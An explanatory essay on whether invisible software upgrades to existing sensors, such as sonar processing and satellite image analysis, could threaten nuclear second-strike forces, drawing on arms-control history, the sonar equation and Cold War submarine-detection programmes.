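# Visible military hardware and invisible software upgrades in the nuclear balance

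## What makes a military capability visible to a rival?

The nuclear balance is the relation between the nuclear forces of rival states, today chiefly the United States, Russia and China. It depends on how many weapons each side has, how many would survive an attack, and what each government believes about the others. Since their first strategic arms agreements in 1972, Washington and Moscow have judged the balance largely by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, which take years to build and can be photographed by satellites.

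A software upgrade improves performance through new code, models or data while the equipment looks the same from outside, so photographs can't reveal it. For example, a navy can load a better detection program onto sonars it already has, and an intelligence agency can run a better recognition model on pictures its satellites already take. How much a rival should worry about such an upgrade depends on what nuclear forces must be able to do to deter.

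### Second strike and the kill chain

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A rival that expects retaliation has little to gain from striking first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways an attacker could remove this capability. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks through which leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived.

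Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's military forces, here its nuclear weapons, but writers use the word loosely. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press defined counterforce attacks as strikes meant to disarm. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), they separated the target from the aim, since a state might hit the same missiles to punish or to coerce. A disarming capability is therefore a narrower idea than counterforce, because it must leave the opponent unable to retaliate in a way that deters. This is very hard to achieve. According to Winter-Levy, a single missile submarine carries up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that sinks all but one has probably still failed.

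An attacker has to find a weapon, identify it as real, track it until a warhead arrives, and then destroy it. This sequence is called the kill chain, and it fails if any step fails. As an illustration, if each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Finding the weapon every time would raise that only to about 73%.

Different weapons break the chain at different points. A silo's location is fixed and known to its enemies, so it relies on concrete for protection. A missile submarine relies on being hard to find. So does a mobile launcher on land (a TEL), a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and it moves often. Submarines are hard to find, according to Winter-Levy, because the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles and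 seawater is almost opaque to radar and other electromagnetic radiation. That leaves mainly sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound and background noise masks it, and modern submarines have propellers, hull coatings and machinery designed to be quiet. Britain's entire nuclear deterrent is on submarines. Russia and China also move missiles by road, which Winter-Levy says would be politically unacceptable in the United States.

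Hiding protects a weapon by denying the attacker information, so better information processing directly threatens that protection. Better code doesn't weaken a silo's concrete, though it may help an opponent aim. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technological advances are undermining both the hiding and the hardening of arsenals. Winter-Levy is more doubtful about submarines. He expects their owners to respond with jamming and decoys, and the search for them to remain probabilistic. Both positions are compatible with large gains in sensing, but they differ over whether those gains would produce a force that a leader could use to disarm an opponent.

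### Counting what cannot be opened

States monitor each other's forces mostly through national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors they use to check a rival's compliance with arms agreements without its help. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a RAND analyst's paper that the US government released in 2025, traces the phrase to 1961, when negotiators on a nuclear test ban spoke of "existing means of detection". By the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the wording had become "national technical means". The Soviet side had contributed the word "technical", which Perry remarked could mean very little or a great deal. The United States kept asking for on-site inspectors until 1970, when the Soviet Union refused to discuss them further, and the agreements of 1972 relied on remote observation alone.

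Perry judged that these means could generally confirm limits on numbers and had "at least some ability" to detect significant changes in quality. His examples of the difficulty of judging quality were both in dispute in 1977: the capability of the Soviet Backfire bomber, and whether Moscow could quickly convert the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, into an intercontinental one. In both cases the Americans knew that the weapon existed but disagreed about what it could do.

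Negotiators dealt with this problem in SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The two sides first had to agree on what existed. Their shared data base, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, listed 1,054 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 656 launch tubes on submarines and 574 heavy bombers for the United States in November 1978. The Soviet figures were 1,398, 950 and 156. The totals were 2,284 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union, and the treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 that was to fall to 2,250.

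These totals count launchers and aircraft, which a satellite can pick out. A satellite can't see the warheads inside a nose cone. Many missiles of the period carried several warheads, each with its own target (MIRVs), and a silo with such a missile could look just like a silo without one. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979, Federation of American Scientists copy) therefore counted weapons by type. Once a side had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. Once it had flown a cruise missile beyond 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. All the ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, also counted as MIRVed.

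Under a type rule, the owner of an ambiguous weapon must either accept the higher count or make the difference visible. SALT II exempted a plane of a heavy-bomber type from the limit only if it had "functionally related observable differences", features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job and that the other side could verify by national technical means. The Soviet Union agreed to give such features to 31 Myasishchev tankers, which shared an airframe with a bomber, within six months of the treaty's taking effect.

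The drafters set a lower standard for existing bombers. Any external difference was enough to separate those with long-range cruise missiles from those without, even if it had nothing to do with the mission. According to AirVectors, a hobbyist aviation site, the US Air Force fitted its cruise-missile B-52Gs with small "strakelets" where the wing meets the fuselage, so that reconnaissance satellites could recognise them. Strakelets play no part in launching a cruise missile, so they were reliable only to the extent that the United States had reason to apply them honestly. It had a decent reason, since marking the missile carriers kept the unmarked aircraft out of the tighter count.

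Two other clauses matter for software, probably more than anyone intended. The first is part of the ban on new types of ICBM, which allowed each side one exception. It defined a new type by the missile's number of stages, length, diameter, launch-weight, the payload it could throw, and whether its fuel was liquid or solid. Guidance is not on the list, so a side could make a missile considerably more accurate without it legally becoming a new type. The second clause covers the Tupolev-142, a Soviet submarine-hunting aircraft. The parties agreed to treat it as a different type from the heavy bombers, and they added that nothing prevented its improvement "as an anti-submarine system". The treaty therefore explicitly allowed improvements to a system for hunting submarines, even though it dealt with the weapons that make retaliation possible.

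### What changes when a force improves

Upgrades come in three kinds: a new platform, a physical change inside an existing platform, or new code, models and data. The table shows what different observers could learn about each.

| Kind of upgrade | What satellite images show | What an inspector on site can check | What only a spy or a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New platform, such as a silo field or a submarine | The object, its location and its number, often while it is still under construction | Launch tubes, dimensions, the number of warheads on a chosen missile | War plans, reliability, weaknesses the owner has found |
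| Physical change inside an existing platform | Usually nothing, unless the owner adds an external mark | The altered part, if the host agrees to open the hull, tube or nose cone | The purpose of the change and the gain in performance |
| Software upgrade | Nothing on the equipment itself | The same cabinets, antennas and screens as before | Which version runs, what data went into it, how well it scores |

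Internal physical changes have already caused trouble, as with a new fuze inside an American submarine-launched warhead and the American Aegis Ashore missile-defence sites in Europe, whose launchers Moscow suspected could also fire offensive missiles. Another dispute concerned New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats the Foreign Ministry's complaint that Washington wrongly left 56 Trident II launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers out of its total by classing them as "converted". This is only Moscow's claim. But although New START gave both countries inspectors, a change inside tubes and aircraft that stayed in service still led to an accusation.

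The last two rows overlap in practice. When the US Navy improved the signal processing in its submarines' sonars, for instance, it changed processors as well as programs. The distinction matters little to an outside observer as long as the hull looks the same. It matters more to an inspector, who can photograph a circuit board or weigh a component but would learn very little about a computer's software by looking at it while it is switched off.

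The United States and Russia do not currently inspect each other's nuclear forces. Under New START, an inspector could pick a missile at random and check its warheads against the declared number. The Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that these visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. As a result, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists said in Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026), countries are "really left with national technical means". No replacement is close. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to the Reuters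 report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Seeing, inferring and measuring

People often call a software upgrade "invisible" without distinguishing whether outsiders can see it, whether they can infer it from other evidence, and whether its owner can measure what it does.

The simplest way for a rival to detect an upgrade is to see what changed, either in an image or during an inspection. Images and inspections almost never reveal software upgrades.

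A rival's software is easier to infer than to observe directly, as SALT II shows. A computer directs the manoeuvres by which a MIRVed missile releases its warheads. Neither side could read the other's program, but each could watch the other's flight tests. The negotiators therefore capped the number of release manoeuvres in a test, and counted each one whether or not a warhead came off. They also barred each side from encrypting its test data where this would impede verification. Each side could count what the other's computer could do because a state has to fly a missile before trusting it. Perry made the general point that operational testing and training are the stages of a weapons programme that a state can least conceal.

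Software that interprets sensor data may need no such test. Its owner can run it indoors on old recordings repeatedly, and nobody outside will notice. Rivals then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as purchases, recruitment, unusual data collection, or ships that move as if their crews had new information. Perry warned that some events "may go unremarked merely because they seem unremarkable", and this applies to most of these signs. Even a lucky discovery may be hard to use. Perry noted that a government that publicly accuses a rival also discloses how it found out, and if the source is a spy, it may lose the spy.

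That leaves measurement, which is a problem for the owner. A team that rewrites a missile's guidance code can easily measure the improvement by firing at a test range and recording how far the warhead lands from the target. But the owner of an algorithm that searches for hidden launchers can score it only on launchers whose positions are already known. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the owner has learned from other sources where 60 of them stood on a given day (the figures are illustrative). The algorithm finds 57 of the 60, a score of 95 per cent. The owner still doesn't know how many of the other 40 it found, and those are probably better hidden, so the true total could be anything from 57 to 97. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have good reason to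 question that claim.

How easily a rival can see a capability does not determine how well its owner knows its performance. A missile-defence site is visible from orbit, yet its owner cannot know how it would perform against a real attack. Improved guidance code is hidden from view, but its owner can measure the gain in accuracy to within metres. The upgrades that worry people most, those that find submarines and mobile launchers, are hard for a rival to see or infer, and their owner has difficulty being sure how well they work.

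A government that cannot trust its own algorithm is less likely to risk its cities on it, but its rival does not know about those doubts. Perry thought that in verification the perception of a capability could matter more than the reality. Without inspectors or data exchanges, a rival tends to plan for the worst. It may disperse its launchers or build more in response to an upgrade that works badly or does not exist.

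Two questions therefore need separate answers: how much software alone could add to a state's ability to disarm a rival, given the sensors and weapons it already has, and how anyone outside the programme could know about the improvement. The second question is urgent only to the extent that software could add a lot, and the first place to look for a limit is in what the sensors record.

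## How far can better processing stretch existing sensors?

Software that searches for a submarine or a mobile launcher can use sensor recordings and its programmers' prior knowledge of the target. The collection limit is the most that processing can extract from the recordings, since it cannot recover what the sensors never captured. If no satellite photographed a valley on Tuesday, no algorithm can find the launcher that spent Tuesday parked there. The software could still guess from maps and past habits that a launcher might use the valley, but such a guess is rarely enough for an attacker to know where to aim.

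Many sensors probably perform far below this ceiling because older processing discards much of what they record. How much a state could gain from new software therefore depends on which limits are set by its equipment.

### Equipment and processing

Aperture is the size of the lens, antenna or line of hydrophones (underwater microphones). A larger aperture distinguishes directions more finely and shuts out more noise from other directions. Noise comes partly from the surroundings and partly from the receiver's own electronics. Coverage is the area the sensors observe. The time between satellite passes depends on the number of satellites and their orbits.

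Processing determines the detection threshold, which is how strong a signal must be relative to the noise before the system reports a target. It also determines how long it takes to get a usable position from a recording, and it includes sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors.

Some limits depend on both the sensor and the processing. A radar's owner can reduce noise by listening to a narrower band of frequencies, for example. By the formula in *Detection Theory*, a US Air Force Academy lesson, going from 10 megahertz to 1 megahertz lowers the noise by 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power. But the smallest difference in distance the radar can resolve then grows from 15 metres to 150, which is too coarse to separate a launcher from the building beside it. Synthetic aperture radar, common on imaging satellites, combines echoes collected along the orbit to imitate an antenna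 far longer than the real one. The gain comes from processing, but it depends on the satellite having recorded the timing of each echo precisely.

### The passive sonar equation

Passive sonar listens for the sounds that a submarine makes, whereas active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for an echo. It detects a submarine when

SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

The left-hand side is the signal-to-noise ratio, in the form given on the *SONAR Equation* page of Discovery of Sound in the Sea, a University of Rhode Island educational site. Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power and 3 dB about twice. The numbers here are for a conventional submarine moving at 4 knots just below the surface, an example from *An introduction to the sonar equations with applications* (Coppens and Sanders, 1976), a training text for the US Naval Postgraduate School.

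| Term | What it measures | Example at 1,000 Hz | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source level (SL) | Loudness of the submarine, 1 metre away | 120 dB | The submarine's design and speed |
| Transmission loss (TL) | Weakening of the sound on its way to the sonar | 78 dB at most | Distance and ocean conditions |
| Noise level (NL) | Background sound at the sonar | 62 dB | Weather, shipping, the listener's own machinery |
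| Array gain (AG) | Noise that the array rejects by listening in one direction | 20 dB | Mostly array size, partly processing |
| Detection threshold (DT) | Signal-to-noise ratio needed to report a target | 0 dB | Processing, listening time, tolerance for false alarms |

With these values the two sides are equal at a transmission loss of 78 dB, which occurs at about 17 kilometres in a surface layer 100 metres deep. Replacing the array with a single hydrophone removes the 20 dB of array gain and reduces the range to 800 metres.

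Array gain depends heavily on hardware. By Coppens and Sanders's formula for a long line of hydrophones, an array gain of 20 dB needs a line 50 wavelengths long, or 75 metres at 1,000 Hz. At 100 Hz, where sound travels much farther, it needs 750 metres. Processing can raise array gain somewhat by exploiting differences between the signal and the noise. The textbook chapter *Sonar equations* (Zimmer, 2011) lists array gain and processing gain as separate terms.

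The submarine's crew could also cancel a large software gain by slowing down. For example, in the typical figures that Coppens and Sanders reproduce, a conventional submarine becomes 15 dB quieter at 1,000 Hz when it slows from 10 knots to 4. These figures are old and a poor guide to modern missile submarines.

A detection threshold depends on how much error users accept as well as on how well the signal is processed. According to Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Detection Threshold for Sonar*, a lower threshold catches weaker targets but produces more false alarms. For radar, USAFA gives roughly 13 dB as the signal-to-noise ratio needed to detect a steady target 90% of the time with one false alarm per million looks, and around 21 dB if the echo fluctuates. A claimed software gain in decibels therefore means little unless the detection and false-alarm rates are the same before and after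 the upgrade.

### From decibels to range

If an upgrade lowers a sonar's detection threshold by G decibels, the sonar can still detect a sound after G more decibels of transmission loss. How much this extends its range depends on how quickly sound fades with distance.

Sound that spreads equally in all directions covers the surface of a growing sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Once it reaches the sea surface and the seabed, it spreads more like a cylinder, and its intensity falls only in proportion to distance. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Cylindrical vs. Spherical Spreading* derives a transmission loss of 20·log₁₀(r) for the sphere and 10·log₁₀(r) for the cylinder, where r is the range in metres. The same site's *Propagation Modeling* describes "practical spreading" models, which lie midway between the two and allow for energy lost into the seabed, suggesting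 a loss of about 15·log₁₀(r).

In general, then, the loss is k·log₁₀(r). If the old range was r₁ and the new one is r₂, the extra loss is k·log₁₀(r₂/r₁), and setting this equal to G gives

r₂/r₁ = 10^(G/k)

| Processing gain | k = 20 (spherical) | k = 15 (practical) | k = 10 (cylindrical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 1.4 times the range | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 5 dB | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
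| 10 dB | 3.2 times | 4.6 times | 10 times |

The area that one sonar can search grows with the square of its range, so a 10 dB gain multiplies that area by 10, about 22 or 100, depending on how the sound spreads. Increases this large are the best reason to take invisible sonar upgrades seriously.

The right-hand column is usually too generous, however, because seawater absorbs sound and the surface scatters it, and both losses grow in direct proportion to distance. In the example above, the loss formula of Coppens and Sanders includes 0.26 dB per kilometre for these effects, so another 10 dB of gain would extend the range from 17 kilometres to about 42, roughly 2.4 times. Absorption matters much less at low frequencies. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Sonar Equation Example* gives a loss of only 1.3 dB over 3,000 kilometres at 75 Hz.

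The ocean also bends sound, leaving silent zones and focusing energy in distant rings, so an extra decibel may add nothing at one range and a great deal at another. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) treats both the target's loudness and the local noise as random quantities, so any single detection range is an average over varying conditions.

A recent experiment fits the spherical formula well at short range. A standard tracker discards any data that falls below a threshold at each moment. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) describes a filter that instead keeps the raw hydrophone samples and looks for faint evidence that builds up along a plausible track. In simulation, it detected targets 4 dB weaker than the standard method could. In a test on real recordings, it increased the detection distance from 250 metres to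 390, a factor of 1.56. The formula predicts 1.58 for a 4 dB gain, though the match may be partly luck because the 4 dB figure comes from the simulation and the distances come from the recordings.

### Listening for longer

The simplest way to lower the threshold is to listen for longer. When nobody knows the form of the signal in advance, Coppens and Sanders explain, the best procedure in ordinary random (Gaussian) noise is to filter a band of frequencies w hertz wide, square the result and add it up over t seconds. For a weak signal the threshold is then

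DT = 5·log₁₀(d/wt)

where d, the detection index, is larger when the owner demands more certainty. Ten times the listening time lowers the threshold by 5 dB. The signal's contribution to the sum grows tenfold, while the random fluctuations in the noise grow only by the square root of ten, so the signal stands out about 3.2 times more clearly, which is 5 dB.

In one of their examples, a submarine 40 kilometres away emits a steady tone at 500 Hz. In a band 100 Hz wide, the tone arrives 8 dB weaker than the noise, yet six seconds of listening give a 50 percent chance of detecting it. Replacing the wide filter with a set of filters each 7 Hz wide, while keeping the same hydrophone, cuts the listening time needed to less than half a second. Much narrower filters wouldn't help, because the motion of a 20-knot target shifts the tone by several hertz. With six seconds of listening in both cases,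 the 7 Hz filters would detect a tone about 6 dB weaker than the wide filter could.

After that, longer listening brings diminishing returns. Starting from six seconds, a gain of 5 dB takes one minute of listening, 10 dB takes ten minutes and 15 dB takes 100 minutes. In 100 minutes a submarine at 10 knots travels about 31 kilometres, so the sonar is no longer adding up sound from one place.

Longer listening may also stop helping once a signal is weak enough. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) showed that small errors in the model of the noise create a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector is unreliable however long it observes. Suppose a sonar's owner knows the background noise only to within 1 dB, or about 26%. A submarine that adds 16% to the total energy, as in the 8 dB example, could then be indistinguishable from slightly louder background noise. Measuring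 the noise in neighbouring frequencies and directions helps, so better modelling can improve detection here when longer listening cannot.

A receiver that knows the waveform in advance can add samples in step with one another (coherent integration), which gains 10 dB for every tenfold increase in data. For 100 radar pulses, USAFA gives 20 dB with this method and about 10 dB without it. The Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate project, which measured ocean temperature by sending sound across the Pacific, shows how large the gain can be. Its signal reached a receiver 3,000 kilometres away at about the same level as the noise, and processing improved the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly 46 dB. But the scientists had designed the signal themselves and transmitted it for 20 minutes at a time, which a submarine crew trying to stay hidden will not do.

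### Where a launcher could be after the photograph

On land, the limit that matters most is often the age of the information. A satellite image shows where a launcher was, and the launcher may then drive away. If it can travel at speed v, the satellites pass every T_p hours and analysis takes T_a hours, then just before the next result arrives the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

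A = π × [v × (T_p + T_a)]²

As an illustration, take a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h and satellites that pass once an hour.

| Time for analysis | Age of last known position just before the next result | Area where the launcher could be | Area just after a result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 hours | about 20,100 km² | about 5,030 km² |
| One minute | 61 minutes | about 5,200 km² | about 1.4 km² |
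| None | 60 minutes | about 5,030 km² | 0 |

Cutting the analysis from an hour to a minute removes about three-quarters of the area in the third column, and a rival's satellites would not detect the change. Removing the last minute as well shrinks the remaining area by only 3%. The area cannot fall below 5,000 square kilometres unless the owner's satellites observe more often.

The floor applies at the worst moment for the attacker, who can choose a better one. With one-minute analysis, an attacker who fires immediately after a result starts with an area of only 1.4 km². But the launcher keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. Over those 10 minutes and the minute of analysis, the launcher could drive about 7.3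 kilometres, which makes the area about 170 km² unless the weapon receives updates on the way. An attacker who wants to disarm a rival must also catch all the launchers at once. If they are spread over a large country, the satellites pass over them at different times, and the average area at any moment would be about 1,700 km² even with instant analysis.

Roads shrink all of these areas, because a heavy launcher can't drive everywhere. They also reduce the advantage of fast analysis. On a single long road, the launcher could be anywhere along 160 kilometres after two hours, or 81 kilometres after 61 minutes, so the faster software cuts the search roughly in half, rather than to a quarter as in the open circle. On a dense road network, the reduction is closer to that in the open circle.

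Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, at locations an attacker already knows. Faster analysis of sensor data therefore becomes important only once a government that fears an attack has sent them out.

### What fusion adds

Fusion can make several weak detections into a strong one. Suppose a patch of ground has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding a launcher. A sensor reports a launcher in half of the patches that hold one and in 1% of the patches that don't, so a report is 50 times as likely if a launcher is there. One report raises the chance from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Two reports from independent sensors raise it to about 20%, and three to about 93%. But all three sensors would report a given launcher only one time in eight, so an attacker would seldom be this confident.

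The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If a fuel truck resembles a launcher on both radar and camera for the same reason, the second report adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 0.5%. Decoys exploit this by copying several features at once. Sonar has a similar problem because every hydrophone depends on the noise the submarine makes. When the crew slows down, all the hydrophones lose the signal together, and combining their reports can't make their errors independent.

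Fusion also fills gaps, so software can lower a limit that seemed to be set by the equipment. One passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound, while two in different places can fix its position where the directions cross. In the satellite example, suppose another agency or a commercial company has satellites that pass halfway between those of the first group. If one system merges the two sets of images immediately, the longest gap falls from 60 minutes to 30 and the area from about 5,030 km² to about 1,260 km², without any new launches. A rival could count the satellites in both groups, but it couldn't see whether anyone was combining their images. If someone was, an estimate of the area based on the first group alone would be four times too high.

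The collection limit still applies to the combined recordings. If the launcher is in a tunnel when both groups pass, merging the images doesn't help.

### What machine learning changes

Earlier signal processing looked for features that engineers had specified, such as a steady tone or a bright shape of a certain length. A neural network learns its features from examples, which helps when no engineer can write down what distinguishes a launcher from a logging truck. One network can take in several types of data. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) applies large language models to passive sonar, using them to write reports of a target's direction, range and signal-to-noise ratio. Software can also examine every recording from every sensor around the clock, which no navy has enough trained operators to do.

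Searching more data creates more chances for a false alarm. Coppens and Sanders calculate that ten filters, each sampled once a second with a 1% false-alarm probability, produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A system that searches a thousand times as much data needs a far stricter threshold for each detection, which offsets some of its gain. The same problem is severe in image search.

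In white Gaussian noise, which is random and equally strong at all frequencies, no detector can beat the matched filter, which searches for an exact copy of the signal. *On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters* (2025) compared neural networks with this filter and with statistical methods. When some of the signal's parameters are unknown, no single detector is best, and a network may find a better compromise than a hand-made rule. The most it can gain is the gap between the old method and the matched filter. By USAFA's figures for combining 100 samples, that gap is about 10 dB, or roughly 3.2 times the range with spherical spreading. The gap is probably much smaller for the broadband hiss of water around a hull, which has no fixed waveform to copy, because adding up the energy is already close to the best method in Gaussian noise.

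Real seas are messier than this, and most of the gains from machine learning will probably come from handling those messier conditions. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) reports a network that beat a matched filter combined with a standard direction-finding method. This doesn't break the ceiling, because the matched filter is unbeatable only in the absence of complications such as interference and false "mirror" directions. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the network found 89.5% of positive samples. When the two were equally strong, the other networks in the comparison got considerably worse, and the new network outperformed them.

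If an array records identical data for a target on its left and one on its right, software can remove the mirror direction only by using what it learned in training. It will look accurate on targets that behave like the training examples, but it may fail when a submarine's captain does something new.

Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, but he relies on new sensors rather than better code for existing ones. In his scenario, finding submarines takes dense constellations of radar and laser satellites and fleets of underwater drones, and the same radar satellites would be used to find mobile launchers. AI contributes mainly by making all this cheap to design and build. The hardware would take years to deploy, and a rival could count much of it, starting with an American radar constellation whose first launch he expects in 2028.

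## What did signal processing add to submarine detection?

The US Navy has twice used better signal processing on a large scale to hear submarines that its equipment was missing, first with hydrophones fixed to the seabed during the Cold War and then, from the 1990s, with the sonars on its own submarines. Both efforts helped, but by how much is uncertain in each case, even to some of the people whose job was to measure it.

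### Finding tones in ocean noise

From the 1950s the Navy laid lines of hydrophones on the seabed and connected them by cable to listening stations on shore. It called the network the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) and kept its purpose secret until 1991. The lines were long enough to work with low-frequency sound, which travels farthest.

A submarine's rotating machinery gives off steady tones. A five-bladed propeller turning 120 times a minute, for example, makes a tone at 10 Hz, because ten blades pass a given point each second. Pumps, turbines and generators add other tones. Narrowband analysis splits the recorded sound into many narrow frequency bands and measures the energy in each. SOSUS operators read the result on paper charts, with frequency along one axis and time along the other. A lasting tone appeared as a line among the scattered marks left by random noise.

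Narrow bands help because ocean noise is spread over all frequencies. A filter one-tenth as wide lets in one-tenth of the noise but still all of the tone. Combined with the earlier threshold formula, this means that the faintest detectable tone, measured against the noise in a one-hertz band, is

5·log₁₀(d·w/t)

where w is the filter's width, t the listening time and d the detection index. For the same listening time, narrowing the filter from 100 Hz to 0.1 Hz gains 15 dB, enough to multiply the range by ten under practical spreading.

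A narrow filter can detect a submarine's tone only if the tone stays inside the filter. The submarine's motion shifts a 50 Hz tone by up to about 0.34 Hz at 20 knots but only 0.07 Hz at 4 knots. A missile submarine on slow patrol therefore produces tones steady enough for very narrow filters, although it is also quieter.

### The fast Fourier transform

SOSUS began with analogue analysers. A digital computer does the same job with a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each frequency in a stretch of sound. Calculated directly, a transform of N samples takes about N² multiplications. As an illustration, distinguishing frequencies 0.1 Hz apart takes about ten seconds of sound. At 400 samples a second, that is about 4,096 samples, which need nearly 17 million multiplications. An array listening in 100 directions at once would need about 164 million multiplications a second. The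 fastest computer of 1964, Control Data's 6600, could do roughly three million.

In 1965 James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton published a much quicker method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half by splitting it again in the same way until nothing is left to split, and combines the results. This takes about N·log₂N multiplications, which is 49,000 in the example instead of 17 million. All 100 directions need fewer than half a million a second.

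Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who advised the US government, did much to bring the method into use. He arranged for Cooley to write the program and urged scientists in other fields to use it. Cooley later said Garwin told him the program was for studying helium crystals, when Garwin's real interest was in detecting Soviet nuclear tests with seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

The FFT gives the same answer as the direct calculation, so it cannot find a tone that a slower computer would have missed in the same recording. It does let a station search more directions and frequencies without falling behind the incoming sound. The 15 dB figure above overestimates what SOSUS gained from going digital, because the analogue analysers already had narrow filters. The gain in any one direction was probably a few decibels at most.

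Cooley and Tukey published their method openly, so Soviet engineers could read about it as easily as American ones. But they couldn't learn from the paper which American stations were using it, or on what.

### How Moscow found out

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys to Soviet intelligence from 1967 until the FBI arrested him in 1985, recruiting accomplices along the way. The keys let Soviet analysts read American naval messages. A message that correctly gives a Soviet submarine's position shows that someone has been tracking it, even if the message doesn't include the method.

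The Soviet Navy responded by making its submarines quieter. Its designers mounted machinery on vibration-absorbing rafts, covered hulls with rubber tiles and improved propellers. *Change in Submarine Sonar*, Bill Johnson's slides about the US sonar programme he managed, plots the noise of Soviet classes from the Victor I through the Victor III to the Akula, which appeared in the 1980s, against that of American classes.

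In the sonar equation, every decibel of quieting cancels a decibel of processing gain. Quieting the machinery also weakens the steady tones that narrowband analysis exploits best. Better processing helps less with the remaining sound, which is mostly the broadband hiss of water around the hull.

The Soviet Navy had reasons to want quiet submarines apart from Walker's spying, which popular accounts often credit for the quieting. The dates are consistent with that, since the Victor III entered service in the late 1970s, about a decade after he started spying. But a submarine's own machinery drowns out the sounds its sonar could otherwise detect, and Soviet engineers could measure how loud their boats were without any spy. They could also expect the Americans, who had been quieting their own submarines since the early 1960s, to be listening.

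Another explanation for quieter Soviet submarines is foreign machinery. In 1987 it became public that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken Western export rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could cut smoother propellers. The equipment arrived in the early 1980s, too late for the Victor III, and could have had little influence on the design of the first Akula, launched in 1984.

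Walker probably made quieting more urgent, and he may have saved the Soviet Navy some years of doubt about whether it was needed, but he couldn't supply the engineering. Measuring his contribution more precisely would require Soviet records of what the naval staff knew when it set noise limits for each class.

### A-RCI

In *The A-RCI Process*, a 2004 article about the same sonar programme in a naval engineering journal, William M. Johnson wrote that by the mid-1990s the US submarine force "had lost the acoustic advantage" over newly built Soviet submarines. The body of the article says only that the force "was losing" it. Johnson had a programme to defend, but a review panel had also reported "serious acoustic superiority issues" in September 1995, according to the chronology in his slides.

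According to Johnson, the traditional remedy was a multi-billion-dollar development lasting 12 years or more. The Navy instead approved Acoustic Rapid Commercial-Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI) in June 1996. A-RCI replaced the sonars' specialised military processors with commercial ones and put a layer of software between the computers and the sonar programs, so that engineers could change either without changing the other. The Navy certified the first version in November 1997 and installed it on USS Augusta the next month. By June 2004 more than 50 submarines had A-RCI.

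The programme released new software, called an advanced processing build, every year and introduced new computers, called a technology insertion, roughly every two years. Companies and naval laboratories submitted competing algorithms, and the developers compared them on recordings made at sea.

Some of the gain came from data that the hydrophones had always supplied but the old processors had discarded. Johnson's slides list linear beamforming among the improvements over DIMUS, an older way of combining hydrophone signals that kept only whether each signal was positive or negative at a given instant. This simplification loses about 2 dB in ordinary random noise, and the loss can be greater when a loud ship is nearby.

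The 1999 build, which improved towed-array processing and involved more than a million lines of code, went from start to deployment in only about 18 months. Work began in January 1999, laboratory evaluation ended in July and a sea test followed in November. The Navy then integrated the software on USS Memphis, which deployed with it in the summer of 2000.

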